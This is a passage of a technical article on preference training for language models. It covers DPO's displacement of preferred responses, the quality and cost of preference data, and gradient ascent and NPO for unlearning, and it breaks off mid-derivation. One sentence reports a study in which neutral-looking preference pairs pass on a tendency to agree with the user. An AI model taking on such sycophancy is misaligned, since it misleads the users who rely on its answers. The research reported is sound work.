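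In a safety experiment, Razin and colleagues had each of two chat models write two responses to each unsafe prompt in a set, then used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. DPO cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts. Training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

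These are deliberately difficult cases. Developers have improved many models with DPO, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in general instruction following. However, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO reduced performance in maths and reasoning, and suggests that displacement can do harm there because so few responses are correct.

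### Why the penalty doesn't prevent it

DPO starts from the RLHF objective, which penalises movement away from the reference model. This penalty does not necessarily prevent displacement, because the DPO loss is computed only on the responses in the dataset. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, proved that the same loss also follows from a weaker objective, in which the penalty covers only those responses. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best solutions to this weaker objective reduce the probability of every response in the dataset, including the preferred ones, to 37% or less of its reference value.

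The decline can also persist. When Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts, 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three.

Another explanation is that the rejected response has more influence on the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes this to the shape of the logarithm. Raising a response's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a log-ratio of 0.59, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 gives −1.61. *BPO* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that lowering a response's probability is easier, because making almost any other token more likely will do it. Raising the probability of a particular correct answer requires the model to learn what makes that answer correct.

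A preferred response can also lose probability for a legitimate reason. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raises a response's probability if the response wins comparisons more often than the model's current log-ratios imply, and lowers it if the response wins less often. For example, if a response wins 60% of its comparisons but the log-ratios imply 73%, DPO lowers its probability.

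### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to choose better pairs. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. These tended to contain one refusal and one harmful answer, rather than two of the same kind. Training on them raised the refusal rate, whereas training on all the pairs had lowered it. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but with more than that, refusal rates fell again.

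Another remedy is to add the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, which directly penalises any fall in that response's probability. In the same experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports little decline in preferred responses when training with such a term, but does not test whether they would have declined without it.

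Sun and colleagues changed the DPO loss itself, replacing the difference between $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ with the smaller of $\hat r_w$ and $-\hat r_l$. A large fall in the rejected response's probability can then no longer make up for a fall in the preferred one's. In the worked example, log-ratios of +2 and −3 now give a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.60, while −8 and −13 give a margin of −0.8 and a loss of 1.17. They tested a version that puts less weight on the rejected response, using a 7-billion-parameter maths model and five sets of competition-level problems. Average accuracy rose from 41.0% with ordinary DPO to 44.5%, and the same change to a different preference loss reached 46.7%.

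Pipano and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with a measure that is lowest when a response keeps its reference probability. In the resulting loss, SquaredPO, each response has its own β, which grows as the response becomes less likely. Preferred responses still lost probability, but less of it. The benefit appeared mainly in long training runs:

| Passes through the data | DPO's win rate against the original model | SquaredPO's win rate |
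|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

GPT-4 judged these summaries. SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but barely improved on the original model. After a single pass, DPO did slightly better on standard chat benchmarks too, so a developer who stops early may gain little from the new loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a broader 2026 comparison by Li, in which none of 20 DPO variants beat DPO itself after a statistical correction for testing so many.

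### Which half of the pair matters more

The loss needs both responses, but their quality may not matter equally. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, took a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and gave it five responses to each prompt, which a reward model had sorted from best to worst. They then varied one half of the pair at a time. These are their results for UltraFeedback prompts on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to those of a strong baseline, with a correction for length:

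| Preferred response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | | 12.7 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9 |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8 |

Replacing the worst response with the second best as the rejected half lowered the score by about 3 points, while replacing the best response with the second worst as the preferred half lowered it by almost 11. In another test, Pan and colleagues kept the preferred responses the same and chose worse rejected ones, which widened the gap between the two responses but added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Using better preferred responses with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

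In another experiment, the rejected responses were sampled from the model as it trained. In theory, this makes DPO almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, with a mild pull towards the reference model. Lowering the probability of random samples of a model's own output has almost no effect on average, because the probabilities must still add up to one. Most of the remaining effect comes from raising the probability of the preferred response. The results were consistent with this. This form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses scored 35.8.

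This suggests that DPO's results depend mostly on the preferred response, and Pan and colleagues argue that its quality limits what DPO can achieve. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) instead hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when both are worse than what it already writes.

Their simplest experiment used bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it almost unchanged from 5.9. The pairs that preferred three headings to two had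 taught the model to write more headings without teaching it how many to write.

Pan and colleagues' own analysis helps to explain this. If the preferred and rejected responses come from two independent distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

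The formula adjusts a response's probability based on how much more common it is among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones, whether or not the response is good. If a response is twice as common among the preferred ones, then at β = 0.1 the formula multiplies its probability by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, before rescaling the probabilities to add up to one.

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to general training. They took preferred responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter version, without using a judge to check which was better. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs raised its average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original dataset for that model, built with much larger models and judged by GPT-4o, gave an average of 63.0.

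The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Even in Pan and colleagues' worst case, preferring the second-worst response to the worst doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score, which fits the delta learning hypothesis. Geng and colleagues also found limits to what such pairs can do. Gains were smaller when the preferred responses came from a model much weaker than the one being trained, but once those responses were about as good as the trained model's own, improving them further added little. Widening the quality gap between the preferred and rejected responses also stopped helping beyond about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. The trained model got worse when a 72-billion-parameter model supplied the preferred responses and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model supplied the rejected ones. Both responses lost probability in those runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning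 to avoid good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) later pointed out a weakness in pairs made from only two models. The models differ in style as well as quality. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, a program that looks only at bullet points can identify the preferred response 75% of the time. More data doesn't help, because every pair has the same bias. In one dataset, formatting alone perfectly separated the preferred and rejected responses to maths problems.

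Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on its original preference data, which used responses from many models and an AI judge, and its average on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. Pairs from two models left the average almost unchanged (−0.14 points). In a further test, pairs drawn from nine models without a judge worked better than two-model pairs for three of the four models they trained, but still fell well short of the judged data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that pairs whose content looks neutral can also pass on a tendency to agree with the user.

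According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers of this open model family first tried to improve on older preference data by using stronger models to write the responses, but this brought no gain. Judged pairs did much better once the developers made sure that the rejected responses were clearly worse. Pairs from a strong and a weak model improved a different set of tasks, so the developers combined the two kinds of pair.

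## What preference pairs cost to collect

To make a preference pair, a developer needs a prompt, two responses to it, and someone to read both and choose between them. The developer then checks the choices, discards some of them, and often starts again when the model changes. Choosing between the responses accounts for most of the cost. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) priced a process in which language models did every step. At commercial rates, writing the conversations, each ending in two candidate replies, cost $15.56. Choosing between the replies in the 105,882 conversations that passed a filter cost $1,052.67, partly because the judging model voted 32 times on each pair.

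### Prompts, responses and readers

Prompts cost very little if a product already has users. Many of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. But customers seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues had labelers write the first prompts. OpenAI also had to clean the customers' prompts by removing near-duplicates, keeping at most 200 from any one user and filtering out personal information.

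OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked responses to about 33,000 training prompts. Each prompt yielded six to 36 pairs, for a total of between about 198,000 and 1.2 million.

Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. Lambert, an outsider to the project, first guessed that they had cost about $20 million. He later cut his estimate to about $8 million, or less than $8 a comparison, because he had overlooked that each prompt covered four turns of conversation. He published the correction in *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in his newsletter, Interconnects. At the lower figure, preference data would account for between 18% and 40% of what he thought the whole project cost.

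The price of a comparison depends on who reads the responses and what else they have to do. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) reports what people were paid to compare pieces of code. In a qualifying test, they had 15 minutes for eight pairs at €28 an hour, or about €0.88 a pair. When they also had to give reasons, they were expected to compare six pairs an hour instead of 32, at about €15 an hour, or €2.50 a pair.

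Other published prices range from ten cents to more than ten dollars. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report that a human label took between ten seconds and five minutes. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the prices of human and language-model labels. *HRLAIF* (2024) made the same comparison, with three people paid to judge each pair.

| Year | Source | Human label, per pair | AI label, per pair |
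|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Lee and colleagues | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| 2024 | *HRLAIF* | ¥6.3 (three people) | ¥0.32 for all pairs from nine responses |
| 2025 | Liu and colleagues | $0.10–0.70 | |
| 2026 | *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* | €2.50, with reasons | |
| 2026 | Lambert | $1 to more than $10 | under $0.01 |
| 2026 | Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 | $0.01–0.02 |

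In every source that priced both, AI labels cost at most a tenth as much as human labels. The prices in the table cover different tasks, so they don't show a trend.

### Discarded labels and repeated collection

The price per label understates the cost if some labels are unusable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) paid crowdworkers to decide whether "they" meant one person or several, at a cost of $40.98 per hundred labels. The researchers had to pay everyone but kept only the work of people who passed their checks, so a hundred usable labels cost $93.33. Labels from carefully recruited local students cost more, at $68.75 per hundred, but were cheaper once discarded work was counted.

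Preference data also goes out of date. According to Lambert, comparisons are most useful when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, so a developer who improves the model needs new comparisons. Meta collected Llama 2's preference data in 14 stages.

Developers usually buy comparisons from data companies, which deliver them in weekly batches. Lambert describes a fairly small contract as lasting six weeks and costing about $500,000. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches, while the two sides are still refining the instructions, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Data companies schedule maths and coding experts weeks ahead, so a developer whose model isn't ready can't easily postpone the work. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never contributed to a finished model.

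### How far AI labels have replaced human ones

Lee and colleagues tested whether cheap AI labels could replace human ones. They had Google's PaLM 2 choose between responses, showing it each pair in both orders because it tended to favour one position. They then trained one reward model on the AI's choices and another on human choices, and used each for reinforcement learning. For summaries, human evaluators preferred the model trained with AI labels to a supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained with human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. On prompts that tested harmlessness, evaluators judged 88% of responses harmless from the model trained with AI labels and 76% from the one trained with human labels.

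To compare what the same money buys, Banerjee and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, spending up to $1,000 on AI-labelled data and up to $13,000 on human data. Most of the benefit from AI-labelled data came from the first few hundred dollars. Human pairs cost $1.30 each, so $1,000 bought only 769, and models trained on so few barely improved at helpfulness. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best result with AI-labelled data on helpfulness, but none did on summaries. Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 59% with human data and 72% with AI-labelled data.

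That experiment compared datasets that differed in more than their labels. Stiennon and colleagues gathered the human-labelled summaries in 2020, so those summaries came from much older models than the AI-labelled ones. A language model judged the results, although it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other. Buying more AI-labelled data eventually did harm in one case, where Olmo-3-7B's helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level.

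AI labels aren't always cheap either. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that labeling a text would cost at most $0.0025 with a model running on a researcher's own hardware and about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro. Three crowdworkers cost £0.41 per text.

Many developers now use people to guide AI labelling. Liu and colleagues assembled 40 million pairs from public sources and used human labellers only in the first stage, which covered about a million. In each of eight rounds, they looked for pairs similar to those their reward model had got wrong. Language models labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled ones as examples. The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs. Removing parts of the process in tests confirmed that the human labels improved the result.

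Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI labels, but says these have not completely replaced human labels and that many companies treat human data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Collecting more labels averages out noise but does not remove bias.

### What noisy labels cost

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. Researchers on the earlier summarisation project agreed 73% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues cite a rate of 63% for Anthropic's early helpfulness data. When two members of Banerjee's team judged 50 pairs of summaries, they agreed on 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

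A simple model shows what such rates could mean. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each labeler independently finds it with probability $p$. Two labelers then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

An agreement rate of 73% implies that $p$ is about 84%, so roughly one label in six is wrong. At 63% agreement, one in four is wrong. Taking the majority vote of three labelers with $p$ at 84% raises accuracy to 93% but triples the labelling cost.

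Extra votes help less if a pair has no right answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labelers often have no settled preference to report, especially on complex questions about values. More votes on such a pair make the majority more stable, but it still doesn't measure a preference.

Noise can be especially harmful in safety data. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) examined Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset and found that the preferred responses were often barely less harmful than the rejected ones, and some were toxic. A developer who trains on a pair with a toxic preferred response has paid for data that teaches the model a harmful answer. Duan and colleagues used this finding to justify a method that drops the human-preferred responses. Their evidence comes from automatic scorers, which make mistakes, but it is consistent with the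 low agreement rates.

Expert labels can also measure something other than what the developer wants. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, studied clinicians who chose between two medical answers without knowing which models had written them. The clinicians also rated each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria. These are the results for 5,168 comparisons, though clinicians rated the last two criteria in only about 3,800:

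| Criterion | Preferred answer rated no better | Preferred answer rated worse |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 46.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 39.0% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 45.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 41.5% | 2.4% |

The first column includes the second, so in most of its cases the two answers had equal ratings. The clinicians rarely chose an answer they considered less safe. But depending on the criterion, the preferred answer was rated no safer than the other in 39% to 46% of comparisons, and in 19.8% it had no advantage on any criterion.

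Length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' preferences slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Completeness can matter a great deal in medicine, so the clinicians weren't simply favoring polished writing. Still, a hospital that bought these comparisons to make a model safer would be paying partly for longer answers. The clinicians' separate ratings record safety directly.

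### Attempts to make pairs cheaper

Companies can collect preference pairs at little cost by asking users to compare responses, as ChatGPT does with its side-by-side comparisons. Users also know better than a contractor what they wanted. However, it is difficult to tell which users read the responses. Users write their own prompts, so a company can't check them by planting test questions with known answers.

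Cai and Li suggest showing users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model to distinguish careful users from those who click at random. Suppose careful users choose the stronger model's response 70% of the time. Over 100 comparisons, a careful user will choose it about 70 times and a random clicker about 50 times, which is usually enough to tell them apart. Over ten comparisons, the expected totals are seven and five, and chance can easily hide the difference. The method therefore works best with frequent users.

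The method also needs a separate estimate of how often careful readers prefer the stronger model. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be reading two similar models carefully or two very different ones carelessly. Cai and Li propose having experts judge a few tens of pairs to distinguish these cases. The company also has to show its users some worse responses.

Comparisons taken from existing websites are even cheaper. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, with the higher-scoring comment marked as preferred even though it was posted later and so had less time to collect votes. In Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness tests, all three models did worse after training on these pairs than before. A comment's Reddit score depends on its humour and visibility as well as its helpfulness, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's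 replies.

Automatic checks work better where they apply. A program can mark a correct answer to a maths problem as preferred and a wrong one as rejected. Lambert gives another example, a prompt that asks for a poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with "g". The developer runs the prompt with and without that condition, then uses the first poem as the preferred response and the second as the rejected one, so nobody has to read either.

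### Where negative examples come from

Negative examples don't need a matching good response, so they can come from some sources that would not produce pairs. Duan and colleagues say that bad responses are easier for people to identify and collect, but they cite psychology research rather than prices. The cost depends heavily on the source.

**User reports.** Many chatbots have a thumbs-down button, which lets users label responses for free. The cost comes from checking those labels, since a thumbs-down might mean that the answer was dangerous, too long or merely unwelcome. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports prices for labelling single texts. People labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech at $0.083 each, and GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 for $28, or about $0.001 each. Chatbot responses are usually much longer than TikTok comments, so checking them would cost more.

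**Red-teaming.** Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful responses. Banerjee and colleagues took their human price of $1.30 from a 2022 red-teaming project by Ganguli and colleagues, which paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 attempts. The figure is therefore a more direct guide to the price of an attack than to that of an ordinary comparison, for which it is only rough. Each attempt cost $1.30 to $1.55, and not every attempt succeeds. If one in ten does, each harmful response costs $13 to $15.50, more than most of the comparisons in the price table.

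Finding wrong answers to maths problems, or programs that fail their tests, with an automatic check takes only computing time. The same check also identifies correct answers, so it can usually supply pairs just as easily. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, four attempts have a 75% chance of including both a success and a failure. At a success rate of 1%, that chance falls to 4%, and nearly all the examples the developer gets are negative.

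When someone asks a company to remove a private record or a copyrighted book from a model, the text already exists and the request serves as the label. The company pays to verify the request and find other copies, but it doesn't need anyone to judge responses. Unlike comparisons, these examples don't go out of date when the model changes, because the company is still obliged to remove the text.

### A budget for 10,000 prompts

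The following budget compares pairs with negative examples. It assumes that:

- the prompts come from existing users and cost nothing, and each new response costs $0.001;
- a labeler costs $20 an hour and takes three minutes to compare two responses, or a minute and a half to judge one, which makes $1.00 and $0.50;
- a second labeler repeats 20% of the human judgements;
- an AI label costs $0.01 for a pair and $0.005 for a single response, and a person checks 5% of them;
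- labelers discard 10% of the pairs as too close to call, and 20% of all responses are bad;
- 70% of user reports turn out to be justified.

| Data | Total cost | Usable records | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, human labels | $12,020 | 9,000 | $1.34 |
| Negative examples, human labels | $6,010 | 2,000 | $3.01 |
| Negative examples, from 10,000 user reports | $6,000 | 7,000 | $0.86 |
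| Pairs, AI labels | $620 | 9,000 | $0.07 |
| Negative examples, AI labels | $310 | 2,000 | $0.16 |
| Pairs, automatic checks | $20 | 3,200 | $0.006 |
| Negative examples, automatic checks | $10 | 2,000 | $0.005 |

Judging one response costs half as much as judging a pair. But four out of five responses are acceptable, and the labeler has to read those as well, so each negative example costs more than twice as much as a pair. A negative example and a pair would cost the same if 45% of the responses were bad. Negative examples are therefore cheaper mainly when the bad responses have already been identified, for example through user reports. For a developer starting from unsorted responses, switching to AI labels saves about 95% of the cost of human-labeled pairs, far more than the 50% saved by dropping the second response.

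These estimates depend most on the assumptions about the people judging the responses. If only a specialist at $200 an hour could judge them, human-labelled pairs would cost about $120,000 and AI-labelled pairs about $5,100, nearly all of it for the specialist's checks. The table's cost for negative examples leaves out the retain set that unlearning usually needs.

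## Gradient ascent and NPO, which train on undesirable responses alone

The simplest way to train on a negative example is to run ordinary training in reverse. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which makes the response $y$ more likely. Gradient ascent adjusts the model to increase the same quantity, which makes the response less likely. This amounts to minimising

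$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

averaged over the forget set. The reasoning is that if training on a text put it into the model, training in the opposite direction should roughly take it out again.

### Why gradient ascent collapses

The supervised loss cannot fall below zero, because no probability exceeds one, but the gradient ascent loss has no lower limit. It is −4.6 for a response with a probability of 1%, −23 for a probability of $10^{-10}$, and −230 for a probability of $10^{-100}$. No user would ever see the response at either of the last two probabilities, yet moving from one to the other lowers the loss by about 207.

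The push on the model also doesn't weaken as gradient ascent continues. A language model gives every token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, a small increase in its score raises its log-probability at a rate of $1 - p$, and this rate sets the strength of the push on that score. Ordinary training raises the token's probability, so the push shrinks from 0.99 to 0.1 as the probability goes from 1% to 90%. Gradient ascent lowers the probability, so the push grows from 0.1 to 0.99 over the same range and then stays close to one. The push is therefore strongest for tokens the model has already stopped producing, and it changes parameters that the model uses for everything else.

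Zhang and colleagues traced the failure of gradient ascent to this constant push and called the result catastrophic collapse. They used gradient ascent alone to make Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat forget some invented authors, and the model's general ability soon dropped to zero. When they asked who the first US president was, the model repeated "narr" over and over. A developer can stop training before the collapse, but the right moment varied between tasks, and they found no pattern.

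### Gradient ascent as a cheap alternative to RLHF

Before NPO, in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) proposed gradient ascent as an alignment method for developers with little money. They argued that such developers should first stop harmful outputs, since one harmful answer can destroy a user's trust however many good answers follow. Negative examples are enough for that goal, and they expected these to be cheaper to collect than the human-written responses used in RLHF. The review *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) repeats this argument. The argument slightly overstates RLHF's need for human-written responses, since InstructGPT's labelers compared responses generated by models.

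Yao and colleagues wrote that because the method uses no examples of good responses, the best they could expect in reply to a harmful prompt was irrelevant text or nonsense.

The first trials used OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, and harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. After about 200 batches of gradient ascent, the ordinary loss on those answers had risen above 60, but the model still gave harmful replies. One likely reason is that the loss covers only the recorded answers, and a harmful question has many other harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches the harmful replies had stopped, but the model also answered ordinary questions with nonsense.

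Yao and colleagues therefore added two terms to the loss:

$$\epsilon_1 \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x) \;-\; \epsilon_2 \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{random}} \mid x) \;+\; \epsilon_3\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\bigr)$$

The first term is gradient ascent on the harmful answer. The second is ordinary training that pairs the same harmful prompt with a random answer from an unrelated dataset. The random answer is irrelevant but grammatical, so it gives the model coherent text to imitate. The third term keeps the model's predictions on ordinary questions close to those of the original model. The constants $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ set the weight of each term.

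The KL divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF. It averages over the original model's predictions instead of the trained model's, so it penalizes lost abilities much more heavily. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses, the divergence used in RLHF stayed below about 0.69 as one response disappeared, but this one would grow without limit.

Yao and colleagues then compared their method with RLHF, using 200 harmful prompts from the training data and 200 new ones. An automatic classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. The last column gives the share of distinct tokens in the answers, which is low when a model repeats itself:

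| Training of OPT-1.3B | Harmful answers, training prompts | Harmful answers, new prompts | Distinct tokens, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 53% | 0.80 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34% | 38% | 0.81 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.88 |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 3% | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent with random answers | 6% | 7% | 0.82 |
| Gradient ascent with a fixed refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.82 |

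All three gradient ascent runs used ordinary data. According to the list of settings, even the run labelled just "gradient ascent" included the KL term.

Yao and colleagues concluded that unlearning had achieved better alignment than RLHF in about 2% of the computing time. The time saving is believable, since their method is one short fine-tuning run, while RLHF also requires training a reward model and then running PPO. The claim of better alignment is weaker. With negative examples and no refusals, the only run that clearly beat RLHF produced mostly blank space or repetition. With random answers, the model gave 12 harmful replies to the 200 training prompts, against 8 for RLHF, and 14 to the new prompts, against 15. It avoided harm about as well as RLHF, but it had learned to reply to harmful prompts with irrelevant text.

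Larger models did not give such varied answers. When Yao and colleagues trained OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B the same way, with random answers, both mostly repeated a single character in reply to harmful prompts.

Two other experiments had similar results. After Yao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the first Harry Potter book, the model reproduced the text closely enough to count as a leak in 81% of tests. Unlearning reduced this to 1% or less, mainly because the model repeated one character. On misleading factual questions, the three models' rates of false answers fell from 45.5–60% to 8.5–15%. This test counted an answer as false if it resembled a known false answer more than the true one, so gibberish usually passed.

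### How NPO follows from DPO

Zhang and colleagues looked for a loss that would lower a response's probability without pushing forever. They started from the DPO loss, $-\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are β times the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. They treated each item in the forget set as a rejected response and deleted $\hat r_w$. With a constant in front, the result is the NPO loss:

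$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma(-\hat r_l) = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The second form shows why this loss has a lower limit. As the response's probability approaches zero, so does the fraction, leaving the logarithm of 1, which is zero. Without the 1, the loss would be twice the log-ratio and could fall without limit, as in gradient ascent.

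Deleting $\hat r_w$ has the same effect as setting it to zero. NPO therefore still makes a Bradley–Terry comparison, but it compares the bad response with an imaginary one whose log-ratio is always zero, meaning that training never changes the imaginary response's probability. The loss is small when the bad response is unlikely to be preferred in this comparison.

The imaginary response also removes the need to compute $Z(x)$. It answers the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels as it does in DPO. Its log-ratio is zero, so its full reward is $\beta \log Z(x)$. In the earlier example, that is 0.62, between the rewards of 1 for "It is blue." and 0 for "It is green." Under the best model in that example, the green answer would lose to the imaginary response 65% of the time and to the blue answer 73% of the time. NPO can compute the 65% from the green answer's log-ratio alone.

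The substitution changes what the label means, though. A DPO label records that someone read two responses and chose one. Nobody has ever compared the green answer with the imaginary response, so NPO simply assumes that every item in the forget set would lose. For unlearning, this is a reasonable way to express a request for removal. But the opponent has no text and its log-ratio is fixed, so it gives the model nothing to imitate. DPO's gradient has one part that raises the preferred response and another that lowers the rejected one, and only the second part remains in NPO. (Duan and colleagues tested essentially the same loss in an ablation of their alignment method, D2O.)

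### How NPO's push fades

The gradients of the two losses differ only by a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = W\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}}$$

At the start of training, the model and the reference model give the response the same probability, so $W$ is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. The weight then shrinks as the response becomes less likely. If the probability has fallen tenfold and β is 1, the weight is 2 × 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.18. If β is 0.1 and the probability has fallen by the same factor, $0.1^{0.1}$ is about 0.794, and the weight is 2 × 0.794 / (0.794 + 1), or about 0.89.

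| Fall in the response's probability | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| 10 billion times | 1 | 0.18 | almost 0 |

A tenfold fall in the probability of a whole response, which leaves the weight at 0.89, can be a small change per token. A 50-token answer becomes ten times less likely if each token becomes just 4.5% less likely. If each token loses 37% of its probability, which is a more noticeable change in what the model writes, the answer becomes ten billion times less likely. With β = 1, NPO would nearly stop lowering the probability of such an answer while each token was still almost as likely as before.

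The weight $W$ can also exceed 1. If training on other examples makes a forgotten response more likely than it was under the reference model, $W$ rises towards 2 and the update lowers that response's probability more strongly.

When β is very small, the brake hardly works, and NPO becomes gradient ascent. To see this, write $R$ for the log-ratio, so that the loss is $(2/\beta)\log(1 + e^{\beta R})$. For small β, $\log(1 + e^{\beta R})$ is approximately $\log 2 + \beta R/2$, and therefore

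$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} \approx \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + R.$$

The first part is a constant, and $R$ is the gradient ascent loss minus another constant, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Constants don't affect training, so the two methods take the same steps. Zhang and colleagues put a 2 at the front of the NPO loss because without it, the limit would be gradient ascent with half the gradient.

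Because NPO's updates are weaker, it removes the targeted data less strongly than gradient ascent does. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found this difference by measuring how each method's gradients affected the forget set.

### Linear and logarithmic divergence

Zhang and colleagues also proved how quickly each method moves away from the starting model, but for logistic regression, which is much simpler than a language model. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a set of parameters and turns the result into a probability for one of two labels. The proof assumes that the model has at least as many parameters as there are examples to forget, and that the inputs are nearly orthogonal, so a step on one example barely changes the predictions for the others.

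The theorem measures how far the model's raw scores on the forget set, before they become probabilities, have moved from where they began. With $n$ examples and step size $\eta$, after $t$ steps this distance is roughly

$$\text{gradient ascent: } \frac{\eta\, t}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{NPO: } \sqrt{n}\,\log\!\left(\frac{\eta\, t}{n} + 1\right),$$

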